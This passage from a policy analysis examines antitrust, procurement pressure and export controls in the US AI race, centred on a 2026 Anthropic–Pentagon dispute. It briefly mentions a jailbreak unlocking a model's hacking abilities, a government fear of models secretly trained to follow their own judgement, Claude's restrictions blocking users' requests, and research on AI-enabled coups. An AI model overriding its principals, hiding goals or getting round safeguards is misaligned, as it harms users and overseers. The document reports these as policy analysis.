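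The engine contest is stronger evidence that rivalry makes a supplier work harder than that rivalry saves money. The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers could have a similar but probably much weaker effect. The Air Force was by far the most important customer for these fighter engines and could punish a slow supplier by cutting its share of the order. AI developers sell mostly to private customers, and their Pentagon contracts are small compared with what they spend on computing power.

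### Boeing and the case for national champions

Supporters of national champions argue that a country may not have enough money, engineers or customers to support several companies that can each compete with a strong foreign one. Airbus is their best example. European governments backed it from 1970 because their separate aircraft makers were losing to American companies. It grew into Boeing's main rival, so cooperation within Europe made the world market more competitive.

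Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, used Boeing to argue the opposite in a March 2024 speech at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival in large passenger aircraft, in 1997. Khan argued that without competition at home, Boeing cut research, moved production abroad and let its quality slip. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, but airlines had few other places to buy planes. Khan also warned that when a country relies on one company, foreign governments can exploit this by putting pressure on the company.

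Boeing's history does not fit this argument perfectly. Airbus was a strong rival throughout these years, and Boeing hurried the 737 MAX into production partly because it feared losing orders to a new Airbus model. Competition may therefore have contributed to the carelessness that Khan blamed on a lack of competition. McDonnell Douglas was also selling so few passenger aircraft by 1997 that the FTC no longer considered it a meaningful competitor. When the agency cleared the deal, it denied creating a national champion and said only Congress could allow a harmful merger for the sake of American trade.

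In 2001, Mariko Sakakibara and Michael Porter compared a wide range of Japanese industries and found that those with more competition in Japan tended to have a larger share of world exports. The link was strongest in industries that did a lot of research. This weakens the argument that strong exporters need protection from rivals at home, though it does not prove that competition caused their success.

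The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay adds that relying on a few large technology companies weakens the defence industry, because the government comes to depend on them and pays for their monopoly profits with money that could have gone to research.

Whether a national champion or several competing developers would advance AI faster may depend on what limits progress. If the next model requires more chips than any one company can afford, a national champion could build it sooner. If progress depends more on trying many ideas, several developers would probably be faster. The United States already has several developers that can afford to train frontier models, so the case for pooling resources, as Europe did to save its aircraft industry, does not yet apply there.

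### China's use of competition law

China's Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in 2008, and officials have often applied it in ways that help Chinese industry. In 2015, they fined the American chip designer Qualcomm about $975 million and made it charge Chinese phone makers less for its patents. The lower fees helped an industry the government wanted to build up. But South Korea and the United States also brought cases over Qualcomm's licensing, so China had ordinary antitrust reasons to act too.

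Its case against Nvidia looks more strategic. In 2020, China's competition regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The United States later banned the export of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, which made it hard for the company to satisfy both governments. On 9 December 2024, a week after the United States had tightened its controls again, the regulator began investigating whether Nvidia had broken those conditions. It announced a preliminary finding against the company on 15 September 2025, while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid. That November, the White House said China had agreed to end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies.

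The timing strongly suggests that China was using the case to bargain over trade. In O'Keefe's terms, this use of the case was both active and indirect, a combination he found only once in a century of American cases. China may also have wanted to push its AI developers towards Chinese suppliers, but it was probably not trying to speed them up, since they wanted more of Nvidia's chips.

China has also let its own companies stop competing when that suited its industrial policy. In 2015, the government formed CRRC by merging its two main train makers, which had been undercutting each other abroad. Siemens and Alstom, Europe's largest train makers, then said they had to merge to compete with CRRC. The European Commission blocked their merger in 2019 because it expected higher prices in Europe and thought CRRC was unlikely to enter the market there soon.

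Since 2024, the Chinese government has campaigned against "involution", its word for competition so intense that companies cut prices and expand factories until nobody makes a profit. The main targets have been electric cars, solar panels and food delivery. In July 2025, President Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

But China's government has been reluctant to let companies solve this problem themselves. In July 2023, sixteen carmakers signed a pledge that included avoiding "abnormal" prices. Two days later, their trade association withdrew that part because it conflicted with the Anti-Monopoly Law. In January 2026, the competition regulator warned makers of polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, not to agree on prices or output, although officials had spent months urging the industry to cut excess capacity. The government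 wanted companies to compete less but kept the right to decide how. An American government could take the same position on AI by prohibiting developers from agreeing among themselves to slow down, while imposing a slowdown of its own.

### Whether governments in a hurry enforce more or less

When the American government has wanted a technology or more production quickly, it has usually relaxed antitrust. It did so with the wartime suspension, SEMATECH and the agreements that let oil companies keep Europe supplied during the Iran and Suez crises of the 1950s. It also allowed most defence mergers in the 1990s, although the aim then was to save money as military budgets shrank. The rubber case is the only clear example here of enforcement meant to bring a technology sooner. Relaxed enforcement may be even more common relative to lawsuits than these cases suggest, because decisions not to sue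 often leave no public record.

This makes the hypothesis less likely in its broadest form. A government that wanted faster AI would probably begin by letting developers share chips, data centres or research, as the US did with SEMATECH, rather than by suing them. It might also follow the usual practice and approve a merger between two of them, but that could slow development if the models of an AI race are right.

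But most of the companies treated leniently had offered to make something the government needed. A coordinated slowdown would instead delay something the government wanted, so the same desire for speed could lead officials to oppose it. Roosevelt's administration made this distinction in March 1942, when it postponed cases against companies producing for the war but pursued the one whose agreements had left the country short of rubber.

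That is only one precedent, and it is not a full example of using antitrust to favour speed. Standard and IG Farben had divided markets, which the Justice Department would ordinarily have challenged in peacetime too. The war affected which case went ahead while others waited. An AI case would probably be similar: officials would choose to pursue a slowdown that they already had good legal grounds to challenge.

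## The risks of state intervention in the AI race

If officials use antitrust to keep developers racing, they may also stop cooperation that slows nobody down. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic finds a phrase that makes Claude help with a cyberattack, and suspects it works on OpenAI's models too. Warning OpenAI would be legal, but after *Buist*, Anthropic's lawyers may want to approve the call first and make sure nobody mentions delaying a release. The warning might then arrive a week late or not at all, and the public would never find out.

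There is some evidence that developers worry about antitrust law when they consider cooperating on safety. Felstead quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. The request shows that Anthropic was unsure of the law, but not that it gave up any coordination as a result. No developer seems to have said publicly that it dropped safety talks for fear of a suit. Some cooperation has gone ahead without guidance. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information, though Felstead found few public details of how it works.

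In one documented case, a group of large insurers formed the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021, with support from the United Nations, and promised to cut the emissions linked to their policies. Munich Re left in March 2023, saying that insurers had little room to pursue this goal together without "material antitrust risks". That May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members, warning that their targets might be illegal. More than half the members had left by the summer, and the UN closed the alliance in 2024, although no enforcer had sued it.

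The insurers had promised to meet common targets, so their alliance was more like a joint slowdown than a warning about a security flaw. The case is therefore good evidence that the threat of a lawsuit can break up a pact, but weaker evidence that it would stop developers from testing each other's models. Companies can also reduce their legal risk by having lawyers set the agenda for their meetings, which may be enough for most safety work.

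### The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Officials can also pressure one developer at a time. The best example is the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials relied on procurement law rather than antitrust law. The dispute shows how much officials can do to a company that refuses their terms.

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for purposes it forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous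 killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude suppliers they consider a danger to military systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. (Section 708 of the same act could protect a supervised slowdown.) The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a supplier that endangers national security would not also be essential to it.

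Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on projects unrelated to defence. He made the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes.

More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what this meant for them. The company estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in force. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, with safety terms that Amodei dismissed to his staff as "safety theater".

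This looks like a government punishing a cautious company and rewarding a compliant one, and other developers may have drawn that lesson. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. But officials' hostility toward Anthropic soon eased. By April, they were discussing how agencies could use its Mythos model, and in September the company joined the White House's voluntary safety accord.

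### Two courts and one deadline

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because each statute has its own route for challenges. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She cited Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and a complaint in an internal memo about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had also been happy to work with Anthropic under the same restrictions for two years. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his senior officials sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

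Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a military system. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from anyone it liked. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the conservative think tank the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) also criticises officials for making flimsy security allegations against businesses.

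The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the second statute, refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference with the military during a conflict. On 25 September, the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one.

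In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that this statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a technology trade association's critique, explains that the majority considered what Anthropic does but disregarded its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for saboteurs who work by deception. She warned that on the majority's reading, a supplier is a risk if it can enforce contract terms that the Pentagon finds too restrictive.

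Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his observation that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without penalty. The Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same date. The government acted on 27 February, which was both the contract deadline and the day after Amodei's public refusal, so the timing cannot show whether the deadline or the refusal provoked it. The breadth of the measures is better evidence of motive. If the Pentagon distrusted Claude, it had good reason to remove it from military systems, but not to stop a contractor from using it in, say, a civilian payroll department. So the boycott looks more like punishment than the exclusion does.

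The government's best defence comes from AFPI, a Trump-aligned think tank that supported it in the appeals court. AFPI's Joel Thayer argues that a company may decline the military's business, but cannot become part of its systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon change suppliers, but it does not justify the boycott.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, writes that the debates in Congress suggest a narrower law than the majority's reading, which relied on dictionary definitions. The court had not decided by 20 November,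 when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with Claude, not how fast Anthropic developed it. But a developer considering a pause now knows that officials can threaten much of its income within a week, and that a court may take six months to decide whether that was legal. This partly weakens the hypothesis, since officials who can act this quickly have less need for an antitrust suit. However, these methods work best against a company that sells to the government or its contractors, and officials have to use them on one company at a time, whereas antitrust law applies to an agreement among developers and so to everyone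 who joined it.

### The export controls of June 2026

A separate conflict began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that could give users access to Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic had 90 minutes to act and took both models offline for everyone.

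Two weeks later, the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the jailbreak and promised to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick said his officials had reassessed the models' "diversion risks".

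Here the government was holding a developer back, apparently over a real flaw. If criminals could have exploited the flaw within days, a slow and orderly procedure might have done more harm than a hasty one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that officials later intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, so they do not seem to have singled out Anthropic.

The way the complaint reached the government is more troubling. Amazon is Anthropic's investor and cloud supplier, but it also develops its own AI models. It took its concerns to Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was already involved because large banks planned to use Mythos. *Amazon's Anthropic Anxiety Meets Washington's Industrial-Policy Moment* (The Monexus, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon's motive was safety, commercial advantage or both. Without a regular procedure, a company that knows the right official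 can have a competitor's product withdrawn in an afternoon. The same access would help a company that wanted the government to investigate its rivals for slowing down.

### Officials who misunderstand the technology

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic also shows the risk of officials making technical claims that nobody checks. Emil Michael, the senior Pentagon official who wrote the memo justifying the designation, warned that Anthropic might have hidden ways into Claude and could disable it during a military operation.

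Anthropic told Lin's court that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Updating Claude means replacing it with a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test first. The government did not rebut this evidence, and it later backed away from the claim about hidden access. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to follow its own moral judgements. That fear is reasonable because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this way than any other company's model.

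Antitrust officials would need even more technical knowledge to judge a pause. They would have to decide whether a failed test showed a real danger and whether three months was long enough to fix it, at a time when both agencies have lost experienced staff.

Companies make serious mistakes too, as OpenAI did with the July break-in. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, told Axios that the country needs a technically capable agency. She proposes that it assess each company's strongest models regularly, perhaps every quarter, rather than before each release, because companies eager to launch will rush any test they must pass first. Her proposal addresses the complaint about ignorance better than leaving decisions to either side, though the government would have to compete with AI companies for experts.

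### Governments that own or depend on AI companies

A government may judge a company less fairly if it owns part of the company or relies on its products. In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly with grant money it had already promised the company. The Commerce Department, which also decides on export controls, holds the shares. That December, the department agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up that develops lasers for making chips.

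The government does not seem to own a stake in any frontier developer. In June 2026, The Monexus wrote that a government stake in Anthropic would be the first of its kind, and that prediction market traders put the chance of one at 36%. Such markets can have little trading, so the figure shows only that some people took the idea seriously.

If Intel began making chips for a developer that then agreed to pause for a year, Intel's orders would fall, and so would the value of the government's shares. Officials might therefore scrutinize the pause more closely. But the government's $8.9 billion investment is tiny beside the federal budget, and the government took no seat on Intel's board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. The Justice Department, which would bring the antitrust case, does not hold the shares, though it answers to the same president.

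The military's dependence on AI developers probably matters more. Michael, the official who wrote the memo on whether Anthropic was a security risk, had first spent three months negotiating with Amodei. Lin found that the four-page memo contained the government's entire rationale. Even a sincere official is a poor judge of whether a supplier is dangerous when he has just failed to get what he wanted from it. An antitrust agency would at least have to persuade a court, and its lawyers would not be negotiating the Pentagon's purchases.

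### Whether rival states would speed up

If the US government pushes its own developers to move faster, China may speed up too. Each side would then see the other's progress as proof that it had been right to race.

In the late 1950s, for example, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. In September 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, but the true number was about four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union had roughly caught up by the end of the 1960s. Historians disagree about how far each side was responding to the other, because both also had generals and manufacturers who wanted more weapons.

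One country's restraint does not always lead its rivals to hold back, however. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 but then secretly expanded its own programme. Someone who thinks China will develop AI as fast as it can, whatever Americans do, can cite this case.

There is little direct evidence about AI. In July 2025, the month the White House published its plan for winning the race, Xi asked whether every Chinese province needed to develop AI. That does not look like a rush to respond, though he may only have wanted to spend the money more efficiently. China could also speed up without a change of policy, because its companies learn from American models.

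Antitrust enforcement would not prevent a treaty, since a president could agree to limits and ask Congress to impose them. But it could make a treaty harder to negotiate. If fear of enforcement kept American developers from working out how to verify one another's pace, the government would have fewer tested methods to propose to China.

### Safety rules that protect the largest companies

One risk of intervention that slows AI down is that only the largest companies can afford to follow the rules. By the summer of 2026, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had each published a plan for regulation that called for outsiders to test frontier models before release. Amodei proposed a federal agency that could block a model, Hassabis an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, and Altman an international forum led by the United States. To cope with certification, a start-up would have to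 hire lawyers and security staff. Axios notes that the three men's companies already have these, as well as government contacts.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, suggests that regulation can strengthen large companies at the expense of small ones. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after enforcement began in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became about 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

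Legislators can limit the problem by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects most start-ups, but it would not protect a new company that raised enough money to challenge the leaders and passed the revenue threshold before making a profit.

A second danger is that developers will use a safety agreement as cover for an ordinary cartel. The light-bulb industry showed how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In 1924, the leading manufacturers formed the Phoebus cartel, which set the life of an ordinary household bulb at 1,000 hours and fined members whose bulbs lasted longer. A shorter life meant more sales, but there was also a technical argument for it, because a bulb built to last longer gives less light for the same electricity. In 1951, British competition officials concluded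 that no single lifetime was right for every customer.

Officials would have the same trouble with an AI pause. The developers might sincerely fear their next model and also welcome another year of selling the current one. Outside tests and a time limit would make abuse harder, and the developers would still lose customers to any capable rival that had not joined. A pause joined by every leading developer would do the most for safety, but it would also leave customers with no better alternative.

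### A single state-backed project

At the extreme, a government could put frontier development into one project under its control. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The commission wanted to speed up development, so a single project would not necessarily be cautious.

The main objection to state intervention is that it could give a few people too much power. A leader who wants to rule by force has always needed the help of soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom might refuse. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could replace these people. They worried especially about AI systems loyal to one person and about a small group having sole access to the most capable models.

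In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a private company with other customers, whereas an engineer who objected inside a government project could only resign. But having several developers is a limited safeguard, because the Pentagon could turn to a supplier with fewer objections.

Secrecy would add to the danger. Congress paid about $2 billion for the original Manhattan Project, although most members did not know what it was for. Harry Truman did not receive a full briefing on the atomic bomb until 13 days after he became president.

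Supporters can reply that one project would end the race between American companies and be easier to guard against spies. Elected officials would also oversee it, at least in principle, whereas a chief executive answers to investors. These are real advantages, but they depend on oversight that governments have often failed to provide for secret programmes.

### Leaving the pace to the companies

The government could avoid these mistakes by staying out, but then the pace of AI development would depend on commercial rivalry. In the models of an AI race, a catastrophe is much more likely under such rivalry than under a common rule. The employees who signed the July letter described the same competitive pressure from inside the companies.

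The best counterargument is that companies do pause when something frightens them, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. But both pauses followed accidents, and a company that survives many small accidents may still be unprepared for the first large one.

Even staying out would favor racing, because existing law would let the companies race but not agree to stop. A government that wanted to leave the choice to them would have to change the law, which is itself a kind of intervention.

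### How well each risk is evidenced

This section ranks the risks below by the strength of the evidence for them, not by their severity. Anthropic could challenge its designation in court, but legal action could not undo a catastrophe or a successful seizure of power.

| | Risk | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Officials punish a developer for refusing their terms | The measures against Anthropic in early 2026 | Two courts disagreed about the motive |
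| **2** | Officials act hastily or on poor technical grounds | The Pentagon's memo and the 90-minute deadline | The flaw behind the June order seems to have been real |
| **3** | Rivalry alone makes developers go too fast | Employees' statements and the July break-in | Nobody has shown that racing caused the break-in |
| **4** | Fear of lawsuits stops safety cooperation | The insurers' climate alliance | No known example in AI |
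| **5** | Safety rules entrench large companies | Europe's data protection law | Most of the effect faded within a year |
| **6** | A government favours its own interests as owner or customer | The Pentagon's negotiator wrote the risk memo | No known decision turned on a shareholding |
| **7** | Developers run a cartel under a safety label | The light-bulb cartel | The bulb makers' technical argument was partly sound |
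| **8** | Rival states speed up in response | The Cold War missile build-up | Each side also had its own reasons to build |
| **9** | One state-backed project gains too much power | The secrecy of the Manhattan Project | No such AI project exists |

Rivalry ranks third because the economic models of it start from assumptions about how companies behave, while the first two risks rest on orders that officials issued. This placement is the most debatable, since the models all describe how rivalry can make developers careless, and someone who gives weight to them would put it first. Rivalry ranks above the chilling effect because people inside the AI companies have described the competitive pressure, and nobody has yet described lawyers cancelling a safety meeting.
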